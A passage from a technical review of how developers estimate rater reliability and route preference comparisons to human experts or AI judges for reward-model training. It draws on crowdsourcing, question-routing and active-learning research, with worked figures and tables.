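| 100 people, 5 comparisons each | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 100 people, 20 comparisons each | 65% | 83% | 84% |
| 5,000 people, 10 comparisons each | 65% | 75% | 76% |

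With five comparisons per person, pooling was four points better than separate models. With 20, the advantage fell to one point.

Modelling individual tastes can improve an estimate of the consensus. Simpson and Gurevych used a dataset in which 1,442 workers judged which of two arguments was more convincing, with about 11 training comparisons each. Each test held out the arguments on one side of one topic and used all the others for training. On the held-out arguments, crowdGPPL, which models each worker's preferences, predicted the consensus choice 79% of the time. The figure was 77% for a single model shared by all workers and 75% for a version of Crowd-BT, which treats all disagreement as error.

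### Low-rank reward models for new raters

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to reward models. Its model gives each output several basic scores instead of one, and a rater's score is a weighted average of them. The method is called "low-rank" because the number of basic scores is small. Training on many raters fixes how the model calculates these scores, so a new rater's comparisons only have to determine a few weights.

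From about four comparisons per person, *LoRe* correctly predicted new PRISM participants' other choices 71.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% for one shared reward model. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) repeated the test with the same kind of split and didn't find the gain. It also introduced another method, Meta Reward Modeling, which learns starting weights from earlier raters and adjusts them in one small step for each new rater. The table gives accuracy on new raters in percent. The summaries in it are of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each new rater and 100 from each earlier one.

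| Test | Shared model | *LoRe* | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, as Bose and colleagues report | 61.0 | 71.0 | – |
| PRISM, repeated in *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| Summaries, as Bose and colleagues report | 60.0 | 66.2 | – |
| Summaries, repeated in *One Adapts to Any* | 67.8 | 68.6 | 69.6 |

Each paper tests its own method, so neither comparison is neutral, and neither paper explains why their results for *LoRe* on PRISM differ by eight points. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to expect a gain of about one point for a rater with four comparisons. Meta Reward Modeling probably does better because taking a small step from a common starting point works much like shrinkage, while *LoRe* fits each new rater's weights without pulling them toward the average.

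A theoretical result bears on how to collect data for such models. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed a similar design in which a new rater needs only a few coefficients. They bounded the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With $m$ raters who make $n$ judgments each, the bound for large $m$ is roughly proportional to

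$$\sqrt{\frac{W+nB}{mn}},$$

where $W$ is the variance of the error within a rater's judgments and $B$ is the variance between raters. For a fixed total of $mn$ judgments, the bound is lowest at $n=1$, with a different rater for every judgment. If a tenth of the variance lies between raters, taking ten judgments from each raises it by 38%.

Collecting one judgment from each of many raters is best for learning what people in general care about, but useless for learning how reliable each rater is. A developer could compromise by collecting a few judgments from each of many people to train the shared part of the model, and many judgments from each of the few people whose reliability matters most.

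All these models are also scored on whether they predict a rater's next choice, and a rater who consistently misses the same chemistry mistake is as predictable as one who consistently catches it. The models' weights could reveal a preference, such as for longer answers, but the developer still has to decide whether that preference is a bias.

### Evidence from outside the judgments

Most CQA users have answered few questions too. *Expert recommendation in community question answering* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Srba and colleagues counted about 400,000 Stack Overflow users in 2015, of whom more than 169,000 had answered nothing and more than 270,000 had answered at most four questions. To route questions to such users, Srba and colleagues used activity other than answering and data from outside services such as blogs.

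*Cross-Platform Expertise Characterization for Question Routing* (Rawat, 2017) matched Stack Overflow users with their accounts on Twitter and on GitHub, where programmers share code, to find expertise that a count of answers misses. For example, a person who rarely answers questions may have written widely used software. The approach depends on matching the right accounts and on a person's work elsewhere reflecting the skill the question needs.

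For raters, outside information can replace the single group average in the shrinkage formula. If chemists have averaged 85% on chemistry comparisons and other raters 65%, a new chemist starts at 85% and the others at 65%. The value of a trait depends on how much of the variation in reliability it explains. In the Beta(14, 6) group, a trait that explains a share $R$ of the variance reduces the uncertainty about a newcomer as much as

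$$\frac{20R}{1-R}$$

gold items would. A credential that explains half of the variance is worth 20 gold items, and one that explains a fifth is worth five.

Demographic traits seem to be worth almost nothing by this measure. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted how PRISM participants used the rating scale. Only gender had a detectable effect, explaining 1.8% of the variance in how generously they rated. A trait that predicted reliability this weakly would be worth about 0.4 of a gold item. Simpson and Gurevych found a similar pattern in comparisons of sushi. Adding region, age group and gender raised accuracy by a point when each person had made five comparisons, and lowered it slightly when they had made more.

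A chemistry degree could predict more about chemistry judgments than age or region does, but neither study tested qualifications in the subject at hand. A supplier could easily test this by comparing the gold-item scores of raters with and without a credential. *Truth Inference at Scale* describes how crowdsourcing platforms commonly filter workers by profile and by how often past clients accepted their work. It concludes that filtering helps but doesn't fully solve the quality problem.

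Developers can also record how long raters take on each judgment. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) criticises earlier models for ignoring how long tasks take, and describes a dataset of tweet judgments in which a long tail of workers made fewer than three judgments each. Timing can help with such workers because a four-second verdict on two long answers is suspicious even if it is the rater's first.

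Written justifications could be even more informative, because raters can pick the better output by luck. Suppose raters either know which of two outputs is better or guess. A rater who is right 70% of the time knows the answer in 40% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time knows it in 20%. If a grader could tell from the explanations which choices came from knowledge, the gap between the raters would grow from 10 to 20 percentage points. The developer would then need about 80 gold items from each rater to tell them apart, compared with 350 without explanations.

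Real graders would make mistakes, and they would need skill and time to read 80 explanations. Some good judges explain themselves badly. A rater can also ask a chatbot to write the explanation, which then reveals little about the rater.

### Gold items and entry tests

Gold items measure accuracy directly, unlike pooling or a credential. A qualification test is a set of gold items that a person answers before starting paid work, so it has the same sampling error. Shrinking each score toward the average for earlier applicants makes a short test more useful.

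A developer can estimate a rater's reliability from gold items and ordinary judgments together. In Dawid–Skene, the developer fixes the probability of the right answer at 1 for each gold item and lets the algorithm estimate the rest. The gold items anchor the error rates, and overlap with other raters provides evidence that would otherwise have to come from more gold items.

A developer can also use test scores to decide how many raters to use. Adding a rater would never make the combined answer worse if the developer knew everyone's exact reliability, because they could ignore anyone unhelpful, but it can when the reliability estimates are noisy. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) studies how to select workers who have answered a few gold questions, when only a limited number can judge each task. Its method often uses fewer top-ranked workers than the limit allows, and the resulting answers are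 almost as good as those from the full number, or better.

### Profiles of unseen experts from a few examples

One overall score from a short test doesn't show what a person is good at. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) developed a way to learn a person's strengths from the same few items. Their system classifies images and hands one to a human expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system is. Earlier systems of this kind worked only with experts whose answers were in the training data, so a hospital would have to retrain the system whenever a new radiologist joined.

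The new system instead receives a context set, a small collection of items with the right answers and the new expert's answers. A neural network turns each item into a list of numbers and averages the lists into a profile of the expert. A second version uses attention, which gives more weight to items that resemble the current one. If the current image is a car, the expert's record on cars counts most. The developer therefore doesn't have to divide the material into subjects in advance. The system is trained on many experts, so it learns which patterns in a context set predict an expert's success.

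Tailor and colleagues used context sets of 50 images for everyday objects and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. Their system made better choices than one that assumed an average expert, and its advantage was largest when experts differed most. In another test, with 100 examples per expert, attention worked better than plain averaging when experts knew only some of the finer categories within a class.

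The experts, however, were simulated. On images of everyday objects, each expert was always right about one of the ten classes and, in the most varied group, right about the others only around 19% of the time. Five examples are enough to show a difference that large. A chemist who is right on 90% of organic comparisons and 70% of inorganic ones would get five out of five in the weaker subject 17% of the time, so the same method would need a much larger context set to detect the difference.

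The method also assumes that newcomers come from the same population as the experts it was trained on. A system trained on profiles of hobbyist programmers could misjudge a professional from their first few answers. Without a context set, the system almost never defers. This is safe when the system can answer on its own, but a developer who never uses unknown raters would learn nothing about them. Tailor and colleagues identified experts who change after training as the next problem, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies this problem.

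### Who certifies the gold items

Gold items and context sets both require somebody to know the right answer. This is easy when crowd workers are spotting adult content. Venanzi and colleagues took the right answers for three datasets from highly trained editorial judges. Finding right answers is much harder when the outputs are long arguments in specialist subjects, because the people writing the gold answers may know no more than the raters being tested.

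Gold answers that are sometimes wrong are effectively the judgments of one more peer. If the certifiers are right 85% of the time, a rater who is right 99% of the time will match them on only 84% of items, assuming independent errors, while a rater who shares all of the certifiers' misconceptions will match them on every item. The test then ranks the less accurate rater first, and the developer can't detect the mistake from the scores.

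Several certifiers are better than one. If three specialists are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Keeping only the items on which all three agree raises this to over 99% but discards 38% of the items. Most of those will be hard, so the test loses the items that best separate good raters from excellent ones. If the specialists trained in the same school of thought, their errors won't be independent, and even unanimous answers may be wrong.

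Some answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. Tests can check a program, and a computer can check a formal proof. A developer can also plant an error in an output by altering a step that a specialist has verified. The altered version is worse than the original, even if nobody can vouch for the other steps. Planting an error requires less knowledge than judging two unfamiliar outputs, and one specialist can produce many such items.

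Raters who catch planted errors may still miss the errors that AI systems make on their own, which can be subtler or of a different kind. Automatic checks have a similar limit, because a developer who can check an output automatically has little need for a human rater. Gold items are therefore easiest to make for the comparisons where human raters are least needed. A developer who uses them to estimate reliability on harder material has to assume that skill on the easier material carries over, and can test this only on the few hard items whose answers eventually become known.

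## Routing comparisons to raters

A developer that knows something about its raters' strengths can use that knowledge to choose who sees each comparison before it collects any judgments. CQA researchers have built many systems that similarly choose who should answer each question. Research on routing comparisons has mostly used simulated raters, and it suggests that the most accurate rater isn't always the best one to ask.

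### A question's path through a router

Zhou, Cong and colleagues proposed an early router in *Routing Questions to the Right Users in Online Communities* (2009). They rank each user $u$ for a question $q$ by

$$p(u \mid q) = \frac{p(q \mid u)\,p(u)}{p(q)}.$$

The term $p(q \mid u)$ is high when the question's words resemble those in threads the user has answered. The term $p(u)$ is the user's authority, computed with a version of PageRank, and $p(q)$ is the same for every user.

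TUEF, the router in *Leveraging Topic Specificity and Social Relationships for Expert Finding*, works in more steps. Suppose it receives the question about swapped dates, with the tags "python" and "excel".

1. TUEF identifies the question's topics. It has already sorted Stack Overflow's tags into ten topics, according to which tags tend to appear together.
2. It gathers candidates in each topic from a pool of experts, who in one month of data each had at least 11 accepted answers and an above-average acceptance rate. One search looks for people who answered similar questions, and another looks for people at the centre of a network that links users with similar records.
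3. It widens the search by taking short random walks through the network from each candidate and adding any experts it meets. On Stack Overflow, this produces 111 candidates per question on average.
4. It describes each candidate with about two dozen numbers, such as reputation, acceptance rate and the similarity of their past questions to the new one. A ranking model trained on earlier questions turns these numbers into a score and sorts the candidates.

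In the second step, TUEF keeps adding people until the estimated chance that none of them will answer falls to 0.001. It calculates this estimate by multiplying each person's chance of failing, $1-\mu_u$, where $\mu_u$ is their acceptance rate adjusted for how active they are in the topic. If everyone has $\mu_u = 0.3$, the search stops at 20 people.

This calculation leaves out how often people would respond to a request. The 30% acceptance rate covers only the answers a person chose to write. If each of the 20 people responded to one request in ten, the chance of getting no acceptable answer would be 54%.

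TUEF's ranking model uses the average time between a person's answers and how much that time varies, which are rough signs of availability. *Topic Community Based Temporal Expertise for Question Routing* handles changing activity more directly by giving an answer from $j$ periods ago a weight of $1/(1+j)$, so an expert who stops posting gradually drops down the list.

Neither method spreads the load. TUEF's month of Stack Overflow data contains about 49,000 questions and 350 experts, so sending each question to just one expert would give each of them 140 a month on average, and the favourites far more. A site could instead choose all the assignments together. If $s_{qu}$ is the score of user $u$ for question $q$, and $x_{qu}$ is 1 when the site sends that question to that user and 0 otherwise, the site would solve

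$$\max \sum_{q,u} s_{qu}\,x_{qu} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_u x_{qu} = k, \;\; \sum_q x_{qu} \le c_u,$$

where $k$ is the number of people per question and $c_u$ is the most questions that user $u$ will accept. Suppose Ana scores 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, while Ben scores 0.85 and 0.3. Ana ranks first for both. If each can take only one, the site should give Ana the second question and Ben the first, for a total of 1.65. Giving Ana her best question would leave Ben with his worst, for a total of 1.2.

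A developer could use the same formula to assign comparisons. Raters' willingness to respond would be less of a problem, because the developer pays them to judge the comparisons they receive.

### TUEF's results on past questions

The table shows how often TUEF ranked the person who wrote the accepted answer first, and how often it ranked them in the top five. The last column gives the best result from a competing method.

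| Site | TUEF, first | TUEF, top five | Best competitor, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 45.9% | 76.0% | 33.7% |
| Unix | 33.1% | 58.1% | 27.6% |
| Server Fault | 26.6% | 54.7% | 27.5% |
| Ask Ubuntu | 24.1% | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Physics | 22.1% | 44.0% | 17.9% |
| Mathematics | 20.7% | 47.8% | 17.0% |

Most of the useful information came from the content of past questions. A version without the network search scored 45.5% on Stack Overflow, almost the same as the full system, while one that used only the network scored 6.2%.

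The test used only questions whose accepted answer came from someone in the expert pool, and these were a minority. TUEF could train its ranking model on only 8,008 of the 39,581 Stack Overflow training questions, because for the rest the accepted answerer either wasn't in the pool or wasn't among the candidates. The choice of candidates also affects the score. TUEF's score on Stack Overflow rose to 80.0% when it ranked only 20 people and the researchers made sure the accepted answerer was among them.

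A larger problem is that these tests score a router on how well it predicts who answered without its help. A specialist who would have given a better answer but never saw the question counts as a wrong choice. To find out whether routing improves answers, a site would have to route live questions and compare the answers with those it gets from ordinary browsing. The TUEF paper calls such online tests the most reliable kind, but its own tests are all offline, and published live tests of CQA routers seem to be rare. The Toutiao contest used records of real notifications, but these showed only whether people responded. So there is good evidence that routers can predict who will answer, but little evidence that they improve the answers askers get.

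### Assigning paid crowd work

Several systems have applied similar ideas to paid crowd work. Pick-A-Crowd matched tasks to workers' interests, using the pages they had liked on Facebook. iCrowd predicted a worker's accuracy on a task from their results on similar ones. DOCS used a knowledge base to sort tasks into domains and estimated each worker's skill in each domain.

Whether such systems can save money depends on whether the same workers come back. Karger, Oh and Shah analysed this in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. In their model, workers arrive one at a time, complete a batch of two-option tasks and leave for good. Worker $j$ is right with probability $p_j$ on every task, and the quality of the crowd is

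$$q = \mathbb{E}\big[(2p_j-1)^2\big],$$

which is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if everyone is always right. To bring the error rate down to $\varepsilon$, the number of answers per task must be proportional to

$$\frac1q\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon.$$

If a tenth of the workers are always right and the rest guess, $q$ is 0.1. If half are always right, $q$ is 0.5 and each task needs a fifth as many answers.

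Karger, Oh and Shah proved that choosing each worker's tasks based on the answers so far reduces the number of answers a developer needs by at most a constant factor. The saving is limited because workers leave before the developer learns which of them are good, and the developer knows nothing about the workers who replace them.

The result is very different if workers can return. Someone who guesses has about a one in a thousand chance of getting ten gold items right. A developer could therefore find the reliable tenth of the crowd with a short test and give them all the work, and one answer per task would be enough. Karger, Oh and Shah concluded that adaptive assignment needs a dependable reputation system. They doubted that open platforms could provide one, since a worker with a bad record can open a new account. They also pointed out that researchers had tested earlier methods for finding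 and reusing good workers only on existing datasets, where they could simulate calling back any worker.

A public arena with anonymous voters is close to the situation in the theorem. Companies that supply expert raters are in a much better position because they check identities and employ the same people repeatedly.

The theorem also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) lets difficulty vary between tasks and assigns work in rounds. Adaptive assignment can then help even if workers never return, because a developer can stop early on tasks where the answers agree and collect more answers on harder ones.

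### Four simulated specialists

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, ran early simulations of choosing raters for human feedback. They used PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns to control simulated machines from comparisons of short clips of behaviour. One task was to balance a pole on a cart, and the other was to make a two-legged figure walk. Four synthetic raters, each with a speciality, judged the clips. A rater's $\beta$ was highest for pairs of clips near the centre of its speciality and fell for pairs farther away.

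The table shows the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. In the first two rows, PEBBLE chose clips that its reward models disagreed on.

| Choice of rater and clips | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Rater with the highest $\beta$ | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest $\beta$, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
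| Highest $\beta$, similar clips with disagreement | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the expert clearly helped with walking, where the gain is nearly seven times its standard error. The gain for balancing is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so five runs aren't enough to rule out chance.

The last two rows address comparisons that nobody is qualified to judge. If the two clips fall in different raters' specialities, every rater has a low $\beta$ for the pair. Choosing similar clips avoids this, but it can also produce pairs from which the model learns little, which may be why it did worse on balancing. A chatbot developer could have the same problem with a question about solvent regulations if one output makes a chemical argument and the other a legal one. Routing can't help in that case unless a rater knows both subjects.

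The simulation gave PEBBLE each rater's true $\beta$ for every pair. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say this wouldn't be feasible with real people, and that their first attempts suggested that expertise would be hard to estimate. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what routing to the most reliable rater could achieve in these tasks than to a forecast.

### When a noisier rater reveals more

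An asker on a community question-answering (CQA) site needs one good answer, so a router should look for the best answerer. A reward model has to learn which of two outputs is better and by how much. A perfect rater always picks the better output, however small the difference, so their choices don't show its size. A rater who makes some mistakes can reveal it if they make them more often when the outputs are close in quality.

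*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the best conference to recommend to a student depends on how much the student prefers one kind of paper to another. The student values benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. The first conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and the second has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. If application papers are worth 8, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If they are worth 6, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. But the three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so a rater who never makes mistakes would make the same choices between them in both.

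In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) explained that raters' mistakes help show how far apart two scores are, because under the Bradley–Terry model raters make more mistakes when the scores are close.

| Score gap | Rater with $\beta = 50$ picks the better item | Rater with $\beta = 1$ picks the better item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost always | 73% |
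| 2 | almost always | 88% |

The careful rater's choices look the same in both rows. The noisy rater's don't, and with enough judgments the developer can calculate the gap from them:

$$\Delta = \frac1\beta\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is how often the rater picks the better item.

Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity, shows which rater to ask. For one judgment on a pair with gap $\Delta$, it is

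$$I = \beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big[1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

The factor $\beta^2$ is larger for careful raters, whose choices respond more strongly to the gap. The rest of the formula approaches zero when a rater almost always makes the same choice.

| Score gap | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 2.20 | 19.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.66 |
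| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

On a close pair, the most careful rater is by far the most informative. But when the gap $\Delta$ is 2, the rater with $\beta = 1$ supplies about five times as much information as the one with $\beta = 3$. The information peaks when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4, so the most informative rater for a pair picks the better item about 92% of the time.

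Barnett and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 21 raters with $\beta$ between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. For each pair, the algorithm chose the rater whose answer it calculated would reduce its expected error the most. After 100 comparisons, it had learned the value of each feature more accurately than methods that always asked the most rational rater or chose one at random. It tended to choose more rational raters at first, when it was learning which restaurants were better, and less rational ones later, when it was learning how much better they were.

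This advantage is probably smaller for a chatbot's reward model. A perfect rater can reveal relative sizes indirectly over many different pairs, for example by accepting a slightly dirtier restaurant in return for much spicier food. Only the overall scale stays hidden, because doubling every score would leave the rater's choices unchanged. The restaurant test counted a wrong scale as an error, but a chatbot developer can offset it by adjusting the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version. Developers can also ask a careful rater how much better the preferred output is, as MultiPref does, although raters differ in how they use such ratings.

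The method assumes that the developer knows each rater's $\beta$, a limitation that Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. If the developer's estimate of $\beta$ is half the true value, every gap will look twice as large as it is.

The mistakes must also come from the difficulty of the comparison. Suppose a rater always knows the better output but clicks the wrong button 12% of the time. A developer who assumes $\beta = 1$ will conclude that every pair has a gap of 2. This could easily happen, because on the reading-level data discussed earlier, a model of occasional lapses fitted real raters slightly better than one with a separate noise level for each rater.

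### Active Teacher Selection

Expert raters usually cost more, and a developer may not need another judgment at all. Freedman and colleagues developed Active Teacher Selection (ATS) to decide both whether to ask for feedback and whom to ask. At each step, the system either acts on what it has learned or pays a rater to compare two items. ATS tracks the probability of each possible set of item values, simulates the consequences of its options several steps ahead, and picks the option with the highest expected long-run benefit.

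In the main test, the system recommended conferences and could consult three simulated professors, with $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Across 20 versions of the task, each run 25 times for 1,000 steps, ATS earned more and estimated the papers' values more accurately than methods that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped learning. When ATS could choose when to ask but was given a random professor, it usually failed to find the best conference.

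The choice between these professors was unusually easy. The first guesses, and the second is right only 52% of the time even when two papers' values differ by 7. The methods with a fixed learning period had to rely on the second professor, which put them at a large disadvantage. Freedman and colleagues suggest that asking this professor can sometimes be more informative than asking the careful one, because mistakes reveal the size of a difference. But measuring a gap to within about one point would take some 40,000 of this professor's answers, by the formula for Fisher information. ATS probably did better in this test because it found the careful professor.

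A second test applied ATS to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "raters" were symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests. Their $\beta$ values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 came from published accuracy data, and their costs from estimated prices of $1.20, $42 and $62. ATS identified the best vaccine with few tests. Giving out vaccines at random without testing earned slightly more during the trial because it saved the cost of tests, but it never identified the best vaccine.

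ATS normally requires every rater's $\beta$, but Freedman and colleagues give a way to estimate these values. If two raters judge the same pair many times, the score gap is the same for both, so the ratio of their log-odds of picking the better item equals the ratio of their $\beta$ values. For example, a rater who picks the better item 88% of the time has twice the $\beta$ of one who picks it 73% of the time.

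In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a careful rater from one who guesses, but not to measure score gaps. Real people would also remember a pair they had judged, so a developer would need many different pairs with similar gaps, and it would already need a good reward model to find them.

### Choosing the comparison and the rater together

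A developer can choose which outputs to compare as well as who rates them, whereas a CQA router has to accept whatever question arrives. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) distinguishes sequential selection, which ranks people for a given item, from joint selection, which scores every combination of item and person. With joint selection, a developer can assign a close pair to a careful rater and an easier pair to a noisier one.

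Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a joint method. Each rater has a separate $\beta$ for each subject. If $z$ is the difference between two outputs' features and $H$ summarises the information collected so far, the value of asking a rater about the pair is

$$\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big[1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]\; z^{\top}H^{-1}z.$$

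The last factor is large when earlier comparisons provide little information about the features that differ between these outputs. It is the same for every rater, so for any pair, the method picks the rater with the most Fisher information. The developer collects the judgment, updates the reward model and repeats the calculation.

In a simulation with 20 raters and 1,000 judgments, choosing both the rater and the comparison at random gave an error of 3.30. The error fell to 2.16 when only the comparison was random, 1.48 when only the rater was random, and 1.25 when neither was. The choice of comparison therefore mattered more than the choice of rater.

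Liu and colleagues then used PRISM to test the method on people's ratings of chatbot outputs. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated a $\beta$ for every combination. They used each method to collect 5,000 judgments and train a reward model, which then picked the best of two to four outputs for each question. The table shows the average score, out of 100, that people had given the chosen outputs. "Batch" is the number of comparisons selected at a time.

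| What the method chose | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, both random | 68.71 | 69.27 |
| Raters only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Comparisons only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Both | 69.74 | 69.78 |

Choosing both worked best each time, but it beat random selection by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing only the raters improved results with the smaller batch and made them slightly worse with the larger one.

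The test also differs from routing work to individual people, because the method selected groups, and individuals within a group may differ greatly. Liu and colleagues fixed every group's $\beta$ at 1 for the first topic, which assumes that all 14 groups judge that topic equally well. Fixing a single value would have been enough to set the scale. PRISM's participants rated the outputs in their own conversations, so usually no other group judged the same outputs. If the method was free to choose another group, that group's judgment had to be simulated. The paper describes the preferences as following its model's formula, which suggests that at least some were simulated.

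### Raters the router never tries

A router that always picks the rater with the best record gives newcomers no work, so they never build a record. It can also shut out good raters after a few unlucky errors. Suppose newcomers start with an estimated accuracy of 70%, the average for the Beta(14, 6) group, and each answers five gold items. About 8% of raters who are right 90% of the time will get three or fewer right and end up with an estimate below 70%. If the router then stops sending them work, their estimates will stay too low.

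CQA routers have the same weakness. The TUEF paper acknowledges that restricting candidates to established experts can exclude people who would suit a question well. *ColdRoute* (2018) uses tags and askers to route questions with no history, but leaves newly registered answerers to future work. This is tolerable on a CQA site because newcomers can still browse and answer whatever they like, whereas raters see only what the developer sends them.

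The simplest remedy is to assign a share of comparisons at random. Suppose the raters the router selects are right 85% of the time and the average rater is right 70% of the time. Assigning 10% of comparisons at random then lowers overall accuracy from 85% to 83.5%. In a project with 10,000 comparisons and 100 raters, each rater gets about ten random comparisons. This is a slow way to learn how accurate each rater is, since distinguishing a rater who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time takes about 350 gold items per rater.

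Thompson sampling concentrates exploration on raters whose reliability is uncertain. For each comparison, the router draws a plausible accuracy for each rater from the range consistent with their record, and picks the rater with the highest draw. A veteran with 300 right answers on 400 gold items has an estimated accuracy near 75%, with little uncertainty. A newcomer's estimate is 70%, but with a much wider range, so the newcomer has the higher draw about a third of the time. As the newcomer's record grows, the range narrows, and the router sends them more or less work depending on how accurate they were.

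Both remedies work only if the developer can check the newcomer's judgments, so some of the newcomer's work must consist of gold items or comparisons that other raters also judge.

### Subjects tied to their raters

Routing also makes the data harder to interpret. If the best raters receive the hardest comparisons, they may appear the worst. Suppose good raters are right on 95% of easy comparisons and 85% of hard ones, while weaker raters are right on 90% and 60%. If the router sends all the hard comparisons to the good raters and all the easy ones to the weaker raters, the good raters will score 85% and the weaker ones 90%. On a random mix of half easy and half hard comparisons, the good raters would score 90% and the weaker ones 75%.

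The same thing can happen between subjects. If only chemists judge chemistry and only lawyers judge law, the reward model can't separate differences between the subjects from differences between their raters. If the chemists prefer long answers, the model will learn to score long chemistry answers higher. It also can't distinguish very careful chemists from chemists whose comparisons are easy.

Randomly assigned comparisons help here too, because each rater then judges some material that the router didn't choose for them. The developer should also record how likely the router was to pick each rater, and can then correct for uneven routing by giving more weight to judgments from raters who were unlikely to be picked. Public datasets don't usually allow this correction, and many lack even rater identifiers.

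Planned overlap would connect the groups more directly. A developer could send 5% of its comparisons to three raters, two from the group that usually judges the subject and one from outside it. For 10,000 comparisons, this adds 1,000 judgments and raises the cost by 10%. The three-rater formula can then place both groups on one scale, which it couldn't do if each comparison went to only one chemist and one lawyer.

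But the outsider has to do better than chance. A lawyer's guesses about reaction mechanisms don't connect the two groups of raters, so the shared comparisons should be ones that both groups can judge, such as those where one output ignores the question. The developer then has to assume that the raters' relative reliability on these comparisons also holds on specialist ones.

### A few people's tastes

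A router that works as intended gives more of the work to fewer people, so their individual tastes have more influence. Suppose half of all raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. If the router gives all the work to ten people whose reliability has nothing to do with this preference, there is a 34% chance that at least seven of them will share the same preference. With 100 people, the chance that at least 70 will share it is less than one in 10,000. Collecting more judgments from the same ten people wouldn't make their preferences more balanced.

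The imbalance can also be systematic. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of $\beta$ could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so that a router asks some groups too rarely. The same can happen if one group's time costs more. Freedman and colleagues suggest auditing the estimates for bias and putting fairness constraints on how the router distributes questions.

The simplest such constraint is a limit on how many comparisons each person may judge, which also spreads the work. The limit lowers the quality of judgments more when rater quality falls quickly down the developer's list. For a popular programming language, the fiftieth-best rater may be nearly as good as the best, but a rare speciality may have only three qualified people.

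How widely to spread the work also depends on what the developer wants from its raters. A few pharmacists may be enough to check a dosage, but ten people can't represent a country's views on politics. Coyne found that technical reports often explain the choice of annotators only partly or not at all, so it's hard for outsiders to tell whether a narrow pool was appropriate.

Coyne's advice to judge each quality separately would help here, because the router could send specialists only the questions about accuracy.

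### Sending comparisons to people or AI judges

When AI judges are available, a router must also decide whether a comparison needs a person. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that the router should choose between human and model and also pick the specific person or model, for instance someone who represents a minority view. Miranda and colleagues, who created MultiPref, built a router that decides which comparisons to give to people. It uses a model they trained to predict how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI judgments.

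When a comparison has a right answer, the basic calculation is simple. Let $p_H$ and $p_A$ be the chances that the person and the AI judge are right, $V$ the value of a correct judgment and $c$ the extra cost of asking the person. The developer should ask the person if

$$V\,(p_H - p_A) > c.$$

If a chemist is right 90% of the time on some kind of comparison and the AI judge is right 70% of the time, the developer should ask the chemist when a correct judgment is worth more than five times the chemist's extra cost. If both are right 90% of the time, the developer should use the AI judge.

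Some developers save time by giving raters the AI's verdict to confirm or correct. But raters who have seen the verdict may lean toward it, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the AI was right.

The developer also needs to know where the AI judge is weak, which is the exploration problem again. If people see only the comparisons on which the AI judge is unsure, they will never find its confident mistakes. A second AI judge may not reveal them either, because AI models can make the same mistakes. The developer therefore has to send people a random sample of the comparisons that the AI judge would otherwise handle alone. With 100,000 such comparisons, a 2% sample gives people 2,000 to check, enough to measure how often they disagree with the AI judge to within about two percentage points. But a subject that makes up 1% of the data would contribute only about 20 of them, so the developer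 would have to sample rare specialities more heavily to find out whether the AI judge can handle them.
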